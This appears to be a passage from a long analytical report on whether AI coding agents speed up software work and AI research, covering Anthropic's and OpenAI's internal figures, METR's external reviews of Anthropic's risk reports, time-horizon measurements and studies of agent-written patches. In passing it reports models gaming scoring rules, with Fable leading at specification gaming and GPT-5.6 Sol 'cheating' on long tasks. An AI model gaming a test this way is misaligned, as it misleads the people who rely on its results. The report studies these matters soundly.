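The timing of the increase doesn't settle the matter either. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, measured by the old question, grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The 42% rise since November therefore doesn't show an acceleration, though percentage growth usually slows as a share gets larger. Firms also seem to have expected the increase. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If cheap code had suddenly made AI practical for many firms, use should have exceeded expectations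 by more, unless firms had already allowed for cheap code.

The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before agents, so the survey doesn't rule out a later effect.

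### How to test the whole route

No published study appears to measure every step from cheaper code to an AI application to more people using AI. The Microsoft study stops at merged pull requests, the marketplace study has no data on how developers built the apps, and the Census Bureau doesn't ask firms what made adoption possible.

A randomised trial could test whether coding agents make software cheaper and whether that leads to wider use of AI. Researchers would recruit firms that want to use a language model for some task but have not yet built the software for it. Every firm would get the same access to the same model, and half of them, chosen at random, would also get coding agents for their developers or contractors. The researchers would record what each project cost and when the software first worked. After six, twelve and twenty-four months, they would check how many employees used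 the software each week. Since both groups could use the same model, any lasting difference in use would come from the coding agents.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 25% of the firms without coding agents had an application in regular use after a year, and agents raised this to 35%, researchers would need about 330 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A second random draw could test Narayanan and Kapoor's argument by giving half of the firms in each group help with training staff and changing procedures. If coding agents raised AI use only in firms that got this help, organisational change would be the main obstacle. If agents raised AI use just as much in firms without it, cheap code could increase AI use more by itself than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

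Such a trial would have the same problem that ruined METR's second one, because many firms would refuse to build software without agents. Researchers could instead vary how much agent use they pay for, or recruit firms with no developers of their own. They could also study cases where access changed for other reasons, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code licences, though Microsoft's engineers had another agent to switch to. If coding tools make AI products cheaper for everybody, the firms without agents can buy those products too. Even in a successful trial, the difference between the groups would then understate how much the tools have spread AI.

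## What AI companies report about their own research

If AI-written software speeds up AI development, it does so at a handful of AI companies, and most of the records that could show whether faster coding speeds up their research are private. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures in 2026, but they chose what to measure and release, and outsiders can check very little of what they published.

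### Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026).

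The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. If an engineer has Claude write all her code but spends as long instructing it and checking its work as she used to spend writing the code herself, Claude's share is 100% and she has saved no time.

Anthropic's second figure is that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in a baseline period, which it gives as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives the same result, but output was already higher in 2025. Anthropic also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few people running many agents could account for a large part of the increase.

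If engineers merge 8 times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything they merged before. People with coding agents are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than they did in 2024. Anthropic says that it can't trace all of Claude's code and that the remaining 20% includes automatically generated files, so Claude's share of the code written by either a person or Claude is probably well above 80%.

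Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude METR's "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated theirs.

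### Who leads the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

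Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method for making such ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

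The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and people no longer had to spend any time on it, that alone would raise output by a factor of 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74), by Amdahl's law. Supervision takes time, so the gain from this part would be smaller, but Claude's help with the rest of the work would add to the total.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment about the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

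Those were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that the models improved, but not that they choose better than researchers do.

In the most ambitious example, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

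OpenAI makes a similar claim in more general terms. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks still needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks. If the agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

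### From 8 times the code to 2.8 times the research

None of these figures measures how much more research people get done, which is what matters most for the development route. In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer this from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He presents the result as his own opinion, says others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

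Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ = 1, research output then grows with the square root of the amount of code, so 8 times as much code yields √8 ≈ 2.83 times as much research output.

Nobody knows σ for AI research, but its value matters surprisingly little. The table applies two rows of Kwa's results to the researcher from the earlier example, who worked 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else.

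| | Before AI | With AI, σ = 0.5 | With AI, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent coding | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| Coding speed | 1 | 23.3 times | 4.8 times |
| Code written | 1 | 8 times | 8 times |
| Hours on other work | 20 | 33 | 7 |
| Research output | 1 | 2.75 times | 2.91 times |

With σ = 0.5, coding and other work are complements, and she shifts most of her coding time to other work. She can write 8 times as much code in the remaining 7 hours only if AI has made her coding about 23 times as fast. Her output rises mainly because she has 33 hours for thinking, planning experiments and interpreting results.

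With σ = 2, where they are substitutes, she codes for most of the week, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. She gains less per hour of coding but gets more value from each extra line, and these differences almost cancel out.

This works because the amount of code reflects both how much faster coding has become and how much researchers want extra code. If coding had become 23 times as fast and extra code were also very valuable, researchers would have written far more than 8 times as much. If we knew only that coding had become 8 times as fast, we would estimate that research output had risen 2.2 times at σ = 0.5 but 4.5 times at σ = 2. Kwa therefore recommends that AI companies measure code output rather than coding speed, provided they can also account for the code's quality.

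The close agreement is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where M is the increase in code and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. The expression in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that. If its engineers had merged 30 times as much code, σ = 0.5 would imply 3.5 times the research output and σ = 2 would imply 8.5 times.

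The share of time spent coding matters more than σ here. The Cobb-Douglas estimate of 2.83 assumes that coding took up half of research time before AI. The estimate would be 2 if the share were a third, and about 3.5 if it were 60%. Kwa says he is very unsure of this share and holds it fixed for simplicity.

He also argues from the eightfold rise that σ is at least 0.5. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he considers implausible. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 doesn't contradict him, because it applies to the stages of software production, not to how one researcher divides her time.

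This argument depends on researchers writing code only when it is worth their time. A reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong points out that the limit at σ = 0, where code could at most double, seems to assume that nobody writes wasted code. If people write code just because it has become easy, the amount of code could increase greatly whatever the value of σ. Another reader says that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

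### How much of the extra code counts

Kwa considers this problem, starting with the possibility that AI speeds up writing low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment. In one version, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Research output rises by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how coding time was originally split between the two.

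AI also tends to use more lines of code for the same job. Kwa estimates the difference using ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI. They added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.22 to 2.57). He calls the 1.83 figure "sketchy". Dividing by it leaves 4.4 times as much real code (8 ÷ 1.83). Combined with the split between low-stakes and high-stakes code, this gives 1.84 to 2.08 times the research output.

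Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. In his experience, the models behind the later growth were not much wordier than the earlier ones. Even if the entire rise to 2.5 times had been padding, the remaining growth would be 3.2-fold, which under Cobb-Douglas would give about 1.8 times the research output. But Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may also let it become more bloated.

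Some of the new code does new work but adds little to the research. At METR, people have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa thinks AI may speed up such work more than 20 times, even though the code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut those errors a thousandfold, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the estimate doesn't show that Claude saved four years of research.

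Researchers may also divide their time badly, though the formula assumes they divide it well. Kwa suspects that many people write more code because coding with AI is fun. Suppose our researcher now codes for 30 hours a week for this reason, leaving 10 hours for everything else. She produces 8 times as much code but half as much other work, so at σ = 1 her output only doubles (√(8 × 0.5) = 2).

The table shows the effect of each correction by itself, with σ = 1. The last column converts research output into the speed of algorithmic progress using Greenblatt's rule, with computing power unchanged.

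| Assumption | Useful code | Research output | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI code is wordier and much of it has little value | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Researchers code for 30 hours instead of 20 | 8 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Coding was a third of research time | 8 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |

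The third row follows a comment by METR's Nate Rush. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. In that case, he says, "the argument falls apart". He agrees with Kwa that researchers at Anthropic could plausibly be getting twice as much done, but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush is also more worried about who counts as a contributor.

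Other corrections would raise the estimate. If AI made the non-coding half of research 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. It would reach the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported only if AI also doubled the speed of everything besides coding. The eightfold figure for code output also covers only about the first half of the quarter, and Kwa calculates that the increase could have passed tenfold by the end of June if the trend continued.

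Kwa gives about 2.5 times the research output as a reasonable central estimate and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. That seems too confident, because several modest corrections would each lower the estimate to about 2, and any two together would lower it further. The eightfold rise is good evidence that coding agents helped Anthropic's researchers substantially, but it is also compatible with a 1.5-times gain in research output.

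### How this fits with less than a doubling of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, that AI had fallen "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic uses such a doubling as a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It added that the speed-up was concentrated in engineering, not research judgment. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

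These statements are compatible with Kwa's estimate because research also depends on computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, with chips held constant, 2.83 times the research output makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double the speed, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

Even 1.77 may overstate the speedup that Anthropic's threshold refers to. If the threshold also covers the third of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs, the overall pace rises only 1.5-fold, and doubling it would take the 5.3-fold gain in labour calculated earlier. Anthropic had not published the method behind its April statement when Kwa wrote, so he could not tell which definition it used.

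Kwa also warns that a threshold based only on AI's contribution could miss a large acceleration. Suppose computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, research would become 5.1 times as fast (8^0.45 × 3.52^0.55), but AI's own contribution would only just have reached a factor of 2.

### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's evidence

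In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's automatic tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's external *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence insufficient to show this.

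The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had meant an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, but one of the five never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it objected that following up only with people whose answers implied high risk could bias the result. It said the survey's title and opening could also do so, because they told staff that the survey would help to rule a higher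 risk level in or out. Anthropic could also have surveyed more people, as it had the previous August, when it asked 132 of its engineers and researchers about AI at work (Anthropic, 2025).

METR's more fundamental objection was that research can speed up dramatically long before AI can do all of it. If AI carried out every experiment and people only set the direction, Anthropic could truthfully report that it had not automated research, even if progress were several times as fast as before. METR recommended that the company track leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

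METR said it judged the risk to be low because of external evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but redacted nothing. METR wants to remove that veto from later reviews.

In the public version of its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

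In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to 2, the exact wording of a threshold matters, because small changes in the baseline, or in how much of the speed-up is credited to AI, can move a company from one side to the other.

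### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI has made research much faster, new models should be improving faster. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, questioned whether they are in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had also rescaled Anthropic's benchmark score for Mythos Preview to match publicly available scores and found a less impressive jump. However, at least one older model's score on his chart doesn't match the public figure.

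Naam's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to the figures in this section. Lines of code, staff opinions and the share of work that Claude leads all describe what goes into research. These figures could all rise steeply while models improved no faster than before, just as commits on GitHub rose far more than releases.

The strongest evidence against him came two months later. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. It found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

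Much of this was invisible to outsiders like Naam, because Anthropic had trained three new models between July and October without releasing them. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer models, as Infobae explains.

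METR is much less certain than the interval suggests. It believes the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report two ways METR might have overestimated the speed-up. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or Anthropic's earlier progress might have been better than its scores indicated. The first possibility is consistent with Naam's doubts about real research, which is often hard to specify and even harder to grade.

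METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that about 80% came from the use of AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI then accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. The closeness to Kwa's 1.77 means little, because Kwa compares Anthropic's researchers with people who have no AI, while METR compares the past year with a period when researchers already used it.

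The measured pace provides a rough check on what employees say. In October, staff reported a 12-fold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. If that gain applied to all labour at the company, overall progress would be about 3 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, at the very top of METR's range. By the same rule, a speed-up of 1.7 times would need researchers to be only about 3.8 times as productive. Models that finished training in the summer were developed with the tools of the preceding months, so their scores may not yet reflect part of any recent gain.

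Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it says its understanding changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

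METR takes no payment for its assessments but acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, give it access to models and computing credits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out. An impression of rapid progress might attract investors but could also bring unwelcome attention from regulators, so it's hard to say which way the company's interests would bias the figures.

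Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against its safety policy.

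## How far the findings carry to newer tools and to AI research

Outsiders can check little of what AI companies report, so they often base their arguments on published studies, especially METR's 2025 trial. Applying those studies to AI research today requires four extrapolations: from early-2025 tools to current ones, from code that passes tests to code that people accept, from maintainers of mature projects to AI researchers, and from single tasks to a whole field.

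### From early-2025 tools to present ones

The tools have clearly improved since early 2025, and people often cite METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, as a measure of the improvement. METR measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, and gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the 2025 trial. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which was tested about a year later.

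A horizon 16 times as long doesn't make developers 16 times as fast, and there is no known rule for converting one into the other. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and a developer has a task that would take her two hours by hand. She gives it to an agent first and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. The table counts only her own working time, assuming she can do something else while the agent runs.

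| | 1-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 33% | 89% |
| Her average time, if instructing and checking take 45 minutes | 125 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Her speed compared with working alone | 0.96 times | 2.1 times |
| Her average time, if instructing and checking take 90 minutes | 170 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Her speed compared with working alone | 0.71 times | 1.2 times |

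The older model slows her down in both cases, even though it solves a third of such tasks. The newer one makes her 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast, depending on how long she spends instructing and checking it. METR's horizon tests don't measure that time. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa says a real conversion would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand. He adds that a model which needs half as many corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each correction will take more work.

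Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and on the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches that rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that requiring higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. These figures are rough, because METR's curve is least trustworthy at very high and very low success rates.

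METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its test contains too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly everything, its horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, depends on a handful of results and on how METR analyses them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Even for Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of under five hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

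The longer horizons are strong evidence that the 19% slowdown is out of date for present tools, but they don't provide a new estimate. More direct evidence points to a speed-up. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests after adopting agents, and in METR's pilot people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) credits newer models with "material acceleration" of developers, though it calls the trial design behind that judgment unreliable. None of this evidence is from a sound randomised comparison of present agents with no AI.

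### From passing tests to acceptable code

Benchmarks like METR's mostly rely on automatic scoring, which can't easily judge whether code is readable or well documented. METR (2025) checked how much this matters by giving an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two of the projects in the slowdown trial. Its code passed the original author's tests 38% of the time. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and 38% is close to the 43% that the curve above gives for tasks of that length with a one-hour horizon.

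METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't properly resolve the issue. The staff estimated that the 15 pull requests needed an average of 42 minutes of repair each, and that the four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26.

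Developers in the trial took longer with AI, although these repair times imply that delegating an issue would save nearly half the time, with 42 minutes to repair the agent's attempt against 78 minutes to do the work by hand. The estimates leave out the time a developer spends instructing the agent, waiting for it and finding out what is wrong. METR's staff could compare each attempt with the finished human version, which a developer doesn't have while the issue is still open.

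A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), asked four maintainers of three popular Python projects to review 296 agent-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed these tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

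The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. But the review favored the agents in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

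It's unclear whether the gap is closing. The models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference isn't statistically significant when only the best model of each period is counted. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which would tend to narrow the gap. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, included no repeat with newer models by mid-November 2026. The finding that maintainers would reject half of these patches may therefore be out of date too.

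### From project maintainers to AI researchers

The developers in the 2025 trial knew their code unusually well, having worked on their projects for an average of 59% of the projects' lifetimes, according to Becker and colleagues. A researcher testing a new training method may write a program from scratch or adapt someone else's, and the trial suggested that AI helps more with unfamiliar work. But AI companies also have engineers who maintain the same training system for years, and they are much more like the trial's developers.

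Code size varies in the same way. In the trial, AI had trouble making wide-ranging changes to large projects. A short script to test one idea avoids that problem, but a change to the system that trains a company's largest models probably doesn't.

Maintainers and AI researchers differ in what they check code for, as well as in how strict they are. Maintainers check style and documentation partly because other people will have to work with the code for years. Nobody needs to document a script that will run once, so many of the faults METR found in the agents' pull requests wouldn't matter in one. A researcher mostly needs to know whether to believe the result, so an experiment has to measure the right thing. A script that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer could send a team in the wrong direction for weeks.

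In a speedrun, one task from AI research, contestants try to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 made mostly marginal improvements to an existing image-recognition program, largely by shortening the training. Fable improved a stronger program that the other two had failed to improve. As the title indicates, Fable also led at specification gaming, which means meeting a scoring rule literally while missing its purpose. This is a serious fault in a researcher, and people have to spend time checking for it.

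Waiting for experiments could further reduce the benefit of faster coding. Suppose a researcher takes four hours to write a program that then runs for 20 hours. If AI halves the writing time, she has her result after 22 hours instead of 24, only 8% sooner. She can avoid some of this waiting by running several experiments at once if she has enough chips. The 2025 trial timed developers' active work on issues that mostly needed no such experiments, so it can't be used to estimate how much waiting matters. There appear to be no published figures on how much of their time AI researchers spend waiting.

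Researchers also spend a lot of time on ideas that fail. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. It estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that didn't work, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. METR describes the estimate as very uncertain. By speeding up coding, AI could let researchers try many more ideas if coding takes up most of each failed attempt, but it will help much less if most of the effort goes into thinking of ideas and interpreting the results.

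Time horizons need adjusting for AI researchers too. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish its tasks faster than the professionals it timed. For an engineer who needs half as long, a 16-hour horizon covers only eight hours of work. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. An agent's skill at coding is therefore poor evidence of its present skill at choosing experiments. Its skill at choosing experiments could also be improving quickly, since METR found broadly similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and robotics.

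### From one task to a whole field

A tool can make every task take longer and still increase a developer's output. Suppose she finishes one task an hour by herself. With agents, each task takes 90 minutes from start to finish but needs only 25 minutes of her attention, so she runs three at once and finishes two an hour. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, yet her output has doubled. Counting only her 25 minutes of attention would make her seem 2.4 times as fast, which also misstates the gain unless she can fill the rest of her time with equally useful work.

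A list of tasks fixed in advance also leaves out what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because of AI. In research these may include a second check of a surprising result or an experiment that nobody had time for. Epoch AI adds that the tasks in real work are bundled together and hard to separate. For example, a researcher who debugs her own program may notice something that suggests the next experiment. If an agent fixes the bug, she saves time but might not notice it.

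METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. If agents became the main readers of code, maintainers might care less about some of the documentation that people need now. They might then accept a patch a few years later that they had rejected in 2026, without any improvement in the model that wrote it.

Combining many studies doesn't solve these problems, because the studies measure such different things. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, systematically reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants, 27 on productivity and 18 on related outcomes such as satisfaction. Together the papers used 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, from the number of commits to how stressed developers feel. A typical paper in either group used five.

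Even time was hard to compare, because some studies timed tasks directly while others asked developers how strongly they agreed with a statement about AI. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down. Of three results on how long pull requests wait for review or approval, one was a significant increase, one was a significant decrease and one was not significant.

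Averaging results across trials can mislead, as three trials from earlier sections show. Peng and colleagues found that developers using AI took 56% less time on a set task, Cui and colleagues found that they completed 26% more pull requests, and METR found that they took 19% more time on real issues. Treating these as gains of 56% and 26% and a loss of 19% gives an average gain of 21%. Converting each to a speed first (2.26, 1.26 and 0.84 times the speed without AI) and taking the geometric mean gives a gain of 34%. Neither number describes any particular tool or group of developers, and adding another study of freelancers or maintainers would change both.

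Wittig and colleagues therefore counted results by direction instead of calculating an average effect. Of 167 results from the 27 productivity papers, 63% were positive, 10% were negative and the rest were neutral or mixed. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% for objective measures. This fits the overestimates in METR's trial, but the comparison is exploratory because some papers contributed several results. The 63% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show how likely AI is to help a company's developers, or by how much.

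The papers often omit information needed to explain why their results differ. Only 15 of the 27 discussed confounding variables (other factors that could account for a result, such as a developer's experience). The review lists 44 of these variables, 21 of which appear only in METR's 2025 trial. Just six of the 45 papers followed people over a long period, so the literature provides little evidence about habits that change over months.

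### Does the 2025 slowdown show that AI cannot speed up AI?

The 2025 trial can't support such a broad conclusion. It tested tools that are now far behind the best, and few of its tasks involved software for language models. A slowdown on some tasks is also compatible with an overall speed-up. Suppose AI adds 19% to the time for half of a team's work and halves the time for the other half. The team then works about 1.18 times as fast as before if it uses AI for everything, and 1.33 times as fast if it uses AI only where it helps.

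The team can get the larger gain only if it knows where AI helps, and the trial gives reason to doubt that it does. The trial's developers were free to work without AI and still ended up slower. The difficulty of judging where AI helps probably carries over better than the 19% slowdown, because people at AI companies also judge the benefit partly by impression. The slowdown might persist in some cases, such as when an expert maintains a large training system and checks every line an agent writes.

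### Does a high share of AI-written code show that it already does?

The opposite inference starts from figures such as the 80% of Anthropic's merged code that AI wrote. Such a share can be high even if AI saves no time, and it depends on how wordy the code is. If AI and people each do half of the work, but AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job (Kwa's rough estimate), then AI has written 65% of the code. Even if coding is faster, AI itself improves sooner only as far as the rest of the research and the limits on computing power allow.

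A low share of AI-written code would be more informative than a high one. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so it can't have saved the company much time by writing code, though it might have helped in other ways, such as answering questions. With a high share, a large speed-up is possible but not certain.
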